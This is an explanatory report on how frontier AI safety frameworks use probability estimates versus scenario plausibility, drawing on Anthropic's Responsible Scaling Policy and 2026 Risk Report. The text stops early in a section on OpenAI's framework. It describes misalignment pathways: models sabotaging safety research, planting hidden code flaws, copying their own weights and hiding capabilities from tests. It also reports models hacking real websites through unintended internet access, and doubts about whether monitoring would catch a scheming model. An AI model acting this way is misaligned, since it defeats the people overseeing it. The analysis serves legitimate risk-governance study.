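# Probability Estimates and Scenario Plausibility in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

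## Probability, plausibility and the thresholds in AI safety policies

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its most capable AI models for severe risks and responding to the results. These risks include a biological attack planned with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and a model that its operators can no longer control. Frameworks contain thresholds, which are levels set in advance at which the developer must act, for example by adding protections or holding back a release. Governments have also begun to put thresholds into law.

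There are two ways to decide where a threshold lies and whether a model has crossed it. One is to estimate how likely a harm is and compare the estimate with a limit. Aviation regulators set limits of this kind. The other is to describe how the harm could happen, ask whether the model could plausibly cause it, and prepare for it without assigning a probability. The oil company Shell used scenarios without probabilities to prepare for the oil crises of the 1970s. AI developers and governments use both methods, sometimes in the same document.

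### Basic terms

In safety engineering, risk is the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take this definition from the international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. They prefer it to the one in general management standards, where risk is any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. Under the safety definition, a description of a severe harm is not a statement of risk unless it includes how likely the harm is.

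A probability estimate is a number, or a range of numbers, for that likelihood. It needs an event and a period, as in "a 1% chance that criminals use this model to cause $100 billion of damage within a year". "A 1% risk from AI" is too vague to be an estimate because it specifies neither.

A threat scenario is a description of a causal path from a model's abilities to a specific severe harm. For instance, a model gives a small group laboratory instructions that work, and the group obtains the materials, grows a pathogen and releases it. Much of the testing in this field measures one link in such a path, called uplift. Uplift is how much the model increases a person's ability to cause harm compared with a stated baseline, such as the same person with a search engine. A plausibility judgement is a conclusion that a scenario is coherent and consistent with what is known. It does not include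 a numerical likelihood.

In practice, people use "plausible" loosely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats plausibility as the test of whether a risk scenario is legitimate, and quotes a 2022 definition that combines likelihood with a judgement of how good the supporting knowledge is. Yet the paper gives no overall estimate for loss of control, on the ground that no validated model specifies how the dangerous properties of an AI system combine. "Plausible" can mean either "possible, as far as anyone can tell" or "likely enough to worry about", and the difference matters a good deal when the word appears in a policy.

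Safeguards are measures that reduce risk, such as refusal training, classifiers that detect misuse, monitoring, access limits, and protection of the model's weights (the files that make up the trained model). Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts the thresholds in use into four kinds in its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

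Compute thresholds are based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk and puts extra duties on their providers. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model exceeds the threshold, but training compute is only loosely related to harm. Because a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless, the Forum would use compute only as a first filter.

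A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as the Forum's example of giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capability thresholds are the most common kind in company frameworks because developers can test for abilities directly. They are still a stand-in for risk, since the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the ability, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared.

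An outcome-based threshold starts with an outcome the developer will not tolerate, such as an epidemic from an engineered pathogen. The developer writes threat scenarios that lead to that outcome, then tests whether the model could uniquely enable one of them. The Forum cites Meta's framework of February 2025 as the example.

A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. The standard example is a limit from US aviation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites federal guidance from 1988 under which the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nuclear regulators set limits of the same form. Aviation can use such a number because engineers have long records of failures and understand how aircraft fail, whereas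 for frontier AI there are very few records and very little understanding of how systems fail.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Most of today's frameworks stem from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, that 16 companies had agreed to them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among them. More organisations joined later.

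Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, says the framework must set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. It promises to continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that residual risk would stay below the thresholds, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below them.

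The commitments are written in terms of risk, but they allow a company to define its thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment context or other factors. A company can therefore meet the commitments without estimating a likelihood.

That freedom makes it unclear what "keeping risk below the threshold" means. If a model crosses a capability threshold its company has written, refusal training and misuse classifiers make the capability harder to reach but do not remove it, so the model literally stays above the threshold whatever the company does. The phrase must then mean that the safeguards are good enough, but the capability threshold does not set a standard for judging them. A risk threshold would provide that standard if anyone could measure risk against it.

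### Using risk limits to set capability limits

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, took up this problem a month after Seoul. They noted that companies had set limits on capabilities but apparently not on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. They also thought companies based capability thresholds mostly on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and hardly considered how likely it was to do so. They argued that this can make thresholds too strict, because other factors may prevent the harm.

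Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or, preferably, a regulator first set a risk threshold, such as a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a given amount of criminal damage. Analysts then map the paths from capabilities to harm and work out at what level of capability, and with what safeguards, the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and everyday decisions rest mainly on it. Risk estimates may also feed directly into a release decision, for example by triggering a notice to the board or more tests. In both uses, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates become more reliable.

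They argue for risk thresholds mostly by arguing against arbitrary capability thresholds. A limit on harm directly addresses what society cares about. Because it uses the same units for every risk, it can reveal that a company is strict about cyberattacks but lax about biological weapons. Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder to decide later that whatever risk a new model carries is acceptable. It also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date.

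Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of estimating risk as the main objection to numerical limits. There are few past incidents, the worst outcomes are rare, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. Nobody can list all the effects of a general-purpose technology. A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Choosing the limit means deciding how much a life is worth and how cautious to be under uncertainty, and other industries have not converged on an answer. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable likelihoods from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

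The compromise seems sensible, but it mostly moves the problem to an earlier step. If the estimates are too poor to decide a release, they are also a rather poor basis for setting the capability threshold that will decide it. The compromise does let analysts make their estimates before they are under pressure from a launch date, and it gives others a chance to criticise them.

Few frameworks had stated their risk tolerance as scenarios combined with probabilities by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a criterion for doing so, and one framework scored 10% on it. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but gives no figure for how likely such harm is.

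### How detail misleads

Plausibility and probability do not merely differ in precision. They can move in opposite directions.

Under the conjunction rule, the probability that A and B both happen cannot exceed the probability of B alone, because every case of "A and B" is also a case of B. Each detail added to a scenario is one more thing that has to be true. If a path to harm has five steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole path has about a 33% chance. Yet readers tend to find the scenario more convincing with all five steps spelled out than with a gap in the middle.

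Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how strong this tendency is. They described a woman named Linda, who was outspoken and concerned with social justice as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable than the first, but 85% chose it. Expertise in the subject matter did not help much. Internists ranking a patient's likely symptoms put an unlikely symptom paired with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone in an average of 91% of direct comparisons. Training in statistics helped more. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a version of the Linda problem.

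The experiments closest to AI policy concern forecasts. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension. Adding a cause more than tripled the estimate, even though both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. Students made a similar error when they gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to a flood of that size caused by an earthquake in California.

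*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on these experiments, answers the objection that people hear "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". Each group of forecasters saw only one of the statements, so nothing prompted that reading. A better objection comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. He argued, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, that many such errors disappear when the experimenter asks about frequencies ("how many out of 100?") instead of the probability of a single event. That may well be right, and asking about frequencies would be an easy improvement wherever it applies. But there is no obvious set of similar cases to count for the first engineered pandemic or the first escape of a model from human control.

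Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and establishing that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them to judge how probable it is. They added that scenarios bias people towards outcomes reached by a chain of likely steps, and away from outcomes that can happen in many separate, individually unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Safeguards fail in the second way, so people may give too much weight to a vivid attack scenario and too little to the many mundane ways a monitoring system can break.

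The same arithmetic affects risk limits. A developer that splits biological attack into ten narrow, non-overlapping scenarios and finds each just under a 1% limit may face a total risk of nearly 10%. American rocket regulators addressed this problem by replacing separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the sum of the old limits.

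### The case for plausibility

Scenario planners have their own argument against relying on probabilities. *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* (Derbyshire, 2016) takes it from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who held that probabilities suit things that repeat, like coin tosses. Some decisions change the circumstances in which people make them, so the same choice never comes up again. Building a new weapon is one example, because the enemy responds to it. Shackle called such decisions "crucial" and thought frequencies were no help with them.

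Shackle's second argument is his response to the usual reply that a probability can express a degree of belief and needs no repetition. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%. Suppose a planner has three outcomes in mind and then thinks of a fourth. She must lower her probability for at least one of the others, even though she has learned nothing against any of them. Shackle proposed that she instead rate how surprised she would be by each outcome. These ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total, so she can add new outcomes without changing her ratings of the others.

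Shackle objected that reserving some probability for "something else" only records that the list of possibilities is incomplete, and gives planners no basis for estimating the size of what is missing. He seems right on the second point, which describes frontier AI rather well. *Dark Speculation* (2025) similarly argues that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when analysts cannot list the relevant events.

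There is also a practical argument for not attaching probabilities to scenarios. Planners at Shell, which had a plan ready when the oil crises came, deliberately left them out in the 1970s. Derbyshire reports that the planners had found that people focused on the odds and stopped examining in detail any future given a low probability, including those that could do great damage.

Derbyshire thinks Shackle's arguments show that plausibility should be preferred to probability, at least for crucial decisions. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, review the history of both terms, reject the choice between them and call for a richer set of combinations. *Dark Speculation* offers one such combination, in which experts describe plausible catastrophes and analysts then assign losses and probabilities to them. American insurers already do part of this for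 terrorism, where the law requires them to project losses from attacks that have never happened.

A later experiment weakens the practical case for using plausibility. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people with university degrees for high and low future values of British Covid deaths and house prices. Some were asked for "probable" values, others for "plausible" or "surprising" ones. If plausibility frees the imagination, the plausible ranges should have been clearly wider than the probable ones, but the difference was small for house prices and not significant for Covid deaths. Asking for "surprising" values did widen the ranges for both. The participants were not experts, and a trained panel might do better. Still, the results suggest that many people who believe they are judging plausibility are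 roughly judging probability without giving a number.

### When is a risk high enough to act on?

A number is of use only if there is something to compare it with. The simplest comparison comes from weighing costs. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens, and C the cost of an action that would prevent it. Without the action the expected loss is p × L. The action is worth its cost when

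p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

The cut-off probability is therefore p* = C/L. It depends on the action as well as the harm, so the same danger has a different cut-off for each possible response.

In this example with invented figures, the harm would cause a loss of $100 billion, and either safeguards or a pause in development would remove the risk entirely. Safeguards cost $50 million, so they are worth their cost if the probability of harm is above 0.05% ($50 million divided by $100 billion). A pause costs $5 billion, so its cut-off is 5%. If the best estimate of the probability is 1%, the expected loss is $1 billion. This is twenty times the cost of the safeguards but a fifth of the cost of the pause, so the estimate supports safeguards but not a pause.

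Doubt about the estimate also matters more for the pause than for the safeguards. If experts' figures run from 0.1% to 10%, all of them should still favour the safeguards, but the pause looks wasteful at 0.1% and necessary at 10%. A plausibility judgement would therefore be enough for the safeguards, provided that "plausible" reliably means more than one chance in 2,000. Deciding on the pause requires knowing whether the chance is above or below one in 20, which cannot be determined from a judgement that the scenario is plausible. The effect of added detail is also harmful here. With a cut-off of 0.3%, the forecasters in Istanbul would have acted on the invasion story and ignored the suspension of relations on its own.

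The assumption that the action removes all of the risk is optimistic. If safeguards remove only half of it, their benefit halves and their cut-off doubles to 0.1%. Once safeguards are in place, a pause can remove only the remaining risk, so the case for it is weaker. A pause may also only delay a harm, and its downsides include the benefits people go without in the meantime.

The formula treats a catastrophe as a financial loss, which many people will not accept for mass deaths. Larger losses lower the cut-off, so if the loss is $10 trillion, the $5 billion pause is worth it when the probability is above 0.05%. But if L grows without limit, p* falls towards zero, and the rule would then justify acting on any scenario that nobody can exclude, even one with no evidence behind it.

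### What it means to rule something out

Several frameworks have instead used a rule-out test, under which a developer acts as if a threshold has been reached unless evidence shows that it has not. This is attractive because a company cannot clear a model for release by failing to look for evidence. The test also seems to avoid probabilities, though whether it does depends on what counts as showing that a threshold has not been reached.

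No set of tests can rule out a dangerous capability with certainty. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers did not find the right way to draw it out. So if "shows" means that the evidence makes the capability sufficiently unlikely, the developer will tolerate some remaining probability q*, perhaps 10% or 1%. The rule is then to act when the probability of the capability is above q*. This is a probability rule with an unwritten cut-off, so two evaluators with the same evidence and beliefs can reach opposite verdicts.

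The probability cut-off for a capability also differs from the cut-off for a harm. Suppose, in the illustrative example above, that the harm can occur only if the model has the capability, and then has a 10% chance of occurring. The 0.05% cut-off for safeguards then corresponds to a 0.5% chance of the capability, and the 5% cut-off for a pause corresponds to a 50% chance. Safeguards would be worthwhile unless the developer is 99.5% sure that the capability is absent. A pause would be worthwhile only if the capability is more likely present than not, so a single test with a single standard of proof cannot serve both decisions.

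On the other reading, a developer rules out a threat scenario without using probability, by finding a necessary step that the model cannot help with. If every step remains possible, the developer acts. This is a judgement of plausibility, and it works well for weak models, which clearly fail at something. As models improve, evaluators find fewer such failures. A scenario with a one in ten chance and a scenario with a one in 100,000 chance are then both "not ruled out", and the developer must respond to both in the same way.

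## Anthropic: from ruling out a capability to estimating risk

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By 2025 the framework centered on a rule-out test, which required Anthropic to apply the safeguards tied to a dangerous capability unless it could show that a model fell short of that capability. In February 2026 the company largely replaced this test with periodic reports that estimate how much risk its models pose, using words such as "low" and "very unlikely".

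### Thresholds tied to safeguards

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025 and is the most developed example of the older method. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its models had to meet ASL-2, which included training against harmful answers and enough security to stop most opportunistic attackers. The stricter ASL-3 required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and protection of the model's weights against theft by non-state attackers.

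Capability thresholds determined when a model needed the stricter level. CBRN-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model with this ability needed ASL-3. CBRN-4 was the ability to substantially help a state weapons programme that already had expert teams. Anthropic expected this to require ASL-4, a level the company had not yet described. Two more thresholds concerned AI research. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

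Anthropic fully tested any model that was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. It asked whether the model was "unlikely" to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in techniques applied after training. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it, upgrade to ASL-3, and check that ASL-4 was unnecessary. This rule-out test therefore defined how sure Anthropic had to be only by the word "unlikely".

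Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic could not clearly rule out having reached CBRN-3. Anthropic had not concluded that the model had reached that threshold, but released it with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025 as a precaution. It did rule out the need for ASL-4.

The rule-out test worked as intended here, since doubt led to more protection. But the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, and applying them was a far smaller burden than holding the model back. The same doubt about CBRN-4 would have created a much larger burden, because Anthropic would have had to invent the safeguards first.

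The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The test had correctly indicated that safeguards were needed, but for eleven months nobody noticed that some of them were off. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026 and judged the risk to be higher than it had in February.

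### Why ruling out became harder

For the AI research thresholds, version 2.2 let Anthropic conclude that a model was far from replacing a researcher if the model could not carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This check works only while models fail these easier tasks. After that, someone has to judge directly whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, which involves much more than passing tests.

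On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

Under version 2.2, a model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold needed a written case identifying the risks from a model that pursues misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers did not intend, and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. To make it matter less whether a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic promised to write such a case for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

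Anthropic had already practised estimating risk in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the models it had deployed by summer 2025. The report found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic likewise called the risk "very low but not negligible". These reports still depend on judgement, but they replace the single question of whether a model has a capability with several questions about its behaviour and the safeguards around it. Outsiders can dispute each answer separately.

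### Version 3

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 statement, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It said that version 3 would involve Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, went through the new text in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. By his account, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, containing:

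- the threat models (its term for threat scenarios) and the evidence on each
- the safeguards in place and an analysis of the remaining risk
- a review of past decisions

When Anthropic releases a new model, it must explain what has changed since the last report. For certain models that it uses only internally, it has 30 days to do so.

The reports cover both absolute risk and marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds given what other companies' models already make possible. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model, the marginal risk of a second one may be close to zero even though its absolute risk is high. When marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need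 to approve it.

Version 3 also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic describes these as public goals and keeps the right to change them. One goal was for Anthropic to find more ways around its own weapons classifiers than outside hackers could. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) records that the company had "moderate confidence" in reaching this goal by January 2027 and reached it in October 2026.

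The larger change is to Anthropic's public commitment, under the older policy, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risk at acceptable levels. As Mowshowitz reads version 3, what Anthropic will do now depends on its competitors. If it has a significant lead, it will proceed only with a "strong argument" that it has dealt with the risks. If competitors have strong safety measures, it will at least match them. He found no promise for the case he considers most likely, in which a close competitor has weaker measures.

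The thresholds changed too. Help with known types of chemical and biological weapons replaced CBRN-3. Help with novel ones replaced CBRN-4, with the added condition that the weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. The thresholds no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons. For AI research, the new threshold was the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, which Mowshowitz equates with the old AI R&D-5. AI R&D-4, which had become so hard to rule out, had no direct successor, but a new category covering sabotage by AI models served much of its purpose.

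Anthropic revised version 3 four times by July:

| Version | In effect from (2026) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | The research threshold means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic may pause development even when the policy does not require it. |
| 3.2 | 29 April | The Trust may request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. |
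| 3.3 | 26 May | A revised threshold for novel weapons, and new rules for updates between reports. |
| 3.4 | 8 July | The version in force in December 2026. |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the research and novel-weapons thresholds as the two changed since February. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the new wording is more specific and that the weapons threshold now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about the other routes to a weapon. The conjunction rule supports his worry, because a threshold that specifies one route is harder to reach than one that covers them all. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

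### Does version 3 commit Anthropic to less?

Mowshowitz argues that the policy no longer has a gate that a model must pass before release, and that Anthropic instead promises a strong argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is strong. He calls the result a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He also objects that people had made important decisions relying on the promises in earlier versions.

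Anthropic's main published reason is that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without them. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee and co-author of the pilot report, gave further reasons, which Mowshowitz recounts. Karnofsky thinks version 3 still serves the policy's original aims, such as pushing the company to improve its safeguards and building agreement about the risks. He also counts it as an advantage that a Risk Report cannot block a release, because staff are then more likely to write an honest and complete one.

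That last argument has some force. Koessler and colleagues had warned that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and companies lose that reason when a high estimate has no consequences. But estimating risk is also much less useful if no level of risk leads to any particular action.

The old policy bound Anthropic less than many people thought, because the company could rewrite it, and did. But critics could point to a written threshold and ask whether a model had crossed it. It is much harder to show that a company has failed to make a "strong argument". Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the reports, but after reading the August one he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed a lot that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming.

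### The argument on misalignment

The 186-page August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July. Its most developed argument concerns misalignment, specifically the risk that a model deliberately uses its access to an organisation's systems in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including a model undermining safety research, planting hidden flaws in code to help future models, and copying its own weights to outside computers. The assessment centres on Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model called Model 2. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that the company did not plan to release Model 2 but was not broadly slowing development.

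Anthropic first divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. Some is unknown and pervasive, meaning that it would show up across many situations. The rest is unknown and context-dependent, meaning that it appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm which safeguards fail to prevent.

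The total is the sum over the three kinds, plus whatever comes from pathways outside the list and from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately. Eight claims supply the terms, all in words:

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities (they can evade oversight undetected) | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
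| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low, with less confidence than Claim 3 |
| 5 | Safeguards prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The threat modelling covers what matters | Sufficient |
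| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | Low |

Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, although it is not a term in the sum. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment, which is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have shown signs. The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models test poorly at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they do. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and hide those capabilities.

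Claim 3 rests on four separate assessments. Anthropic judges severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with training processes it designed to produce misaligned models. It also considers it "somewhat unlikely" that the training it actually used produced such misalignment, and judges such misalignment "unlikely" given the results of its alignment tests. It concludes from these assessments that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

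That step can be sound, because several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. If each of the four pieces alone would lower an even chance to 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, and they are independent, the combined odds are (3/7)^4, or about 0.034, a probability of about 3%. But if all four depend on the assumption that a misaligned model would have revealed its misalignment, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and the probability stays closer to 30%.

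Claim 5 depends on monitoring. Anthropic expects to catch a model at least once during the extensive planning it would need to do serious damage. Mowshowitz doubts this, citing an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. He also disputes Claim 6, because undetected misalignment is unlikely to have been contained.

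Anthropic concludes that the claims support a rating of "very low" for the listed pathways, but it assigns "low" because its uncertainty has grown. Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz agrees with the rating and notes that the total could not have been below "low" because Claim 8 alone is "low".

The risk had already risen at least once without a change in the rating. In April 2026, Anthropic described the risk from a model called Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Nobody outside the company can tell whether the later change from "very low" to "low" reflects a small increase or a tenfold one.

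None of the eight claims compares the risk with a limit. The closest thing to a limit in Mowshowitz's account of version 3 is a standard that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Under this standard, developers should have a strong argument that their models will not carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a global catastrophe". Like a risk threshold, the standard covers both likelihood and severity, but it uses the word "substantially" instead of a number.

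### What "unlikely" could mean

Anthropic puts no percentages in its claims. The definitions that Mowshowitz goes through, such as "pervasive" and "severe", describe kinds of misalignment and not degrees of likelihood. American intelligence agencies faced the same difficulty with their own reports and adopted a standard scale, in a directive known as ICD 203:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
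| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The scale is not Anthropic's, and the company may well mean something different by the same words, but the scale shows how wide a range of probabilities those words can cover. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three independent steps and that each is "unlikely". The probability of all three is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) at the bottom of the scale's range for "unlikely" and about 9% (0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45) at the top. Two people who accept the same argument could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of about eleven.

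Whether that matters depends on the decision. In the earlier example with invented figures, safeguards were justified above a probability of 0.05% and a pause above 5%. The range from 0.8% to 9% therefore supports the safeguards but doesn't settle whether to pause, because the 5% threshold falls within it.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. In the extreme case, where the first step never happens without the other two, the probability of all three is just the probability of one, or 20% to 45%. A milder case is more realistic. Say there is a 20% chance that models have strong covert capabilities. If they do, each of the three steps has a 90% chance, and if they do not, each has a 12.5% chance. Each step then has an overall probability of 28%, which still counts as "unlikely". Multiplying as if the steps were independent gives 2.2%. The correct figure is

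0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 14.7%,

which is almost seven times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which covert capabilities exist. Correlation can also lower the answer, if one step makes another less likely, but a shared cause like this one raises it. Anthropic acknowledges the dependence. According to Mowshowitz, the report concedes that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

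In Claim 3, Anthropic calls severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", which means 5% to 20% on this scale. In Claim 6, it calls safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm. If that means roughly 55% to 80%, the chance that they fail is 20% to 45%. Multiplying this by the 5% to 20% gives 1% to 9%, before considering how much harm such misalignment would do. It would be odd to call that a "very low" risk of catastrophe unless such misalignment usually did little damage. Anthropic presumably has smaller numbers in mind, and publishing them, even as wide ranges, would make its meaning clear.

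### Low risk and a threshold possibly crossed

In the August report's section on AI research, the two methods lead to different conclusions about the same models. Anthropic rated the risk "low". The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. On a test of how far models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

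METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was "very low". For the August report, METR had access to extensive non-public data. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

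Both judgements can be right, since a capability can exist without much chance of catastrophe, but they would have led to different actions. Under the rule in version 2.2, if the models had plausibly passed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to act as though they had unless it could show otherwise. When the decision rests on the overall estimate of risk, Anthropic could continue despite the same finding.

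Outside review of the misalignment argument was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the aim was to keep safety and security measures in step with development. The August report had rated the risks from both misalignment and automated research "low". Nobody could have predicted the pause from those ratings, and they don't show how low the risk would have to be for releases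 to resume.

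## OpenAI: how the Astra model was judged Critical

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is too dangerous. In August 2026, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical, the framework's highest level of cybersecurity capability, and it paused part of its work on the model. Within four weeks, it had both concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level and released the model to the public.

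### What the framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of the policy, dated 15 April 2025, and the one the company applied to Astra. It covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its aim is to prevent "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

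- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat scenario ends in severe harm.
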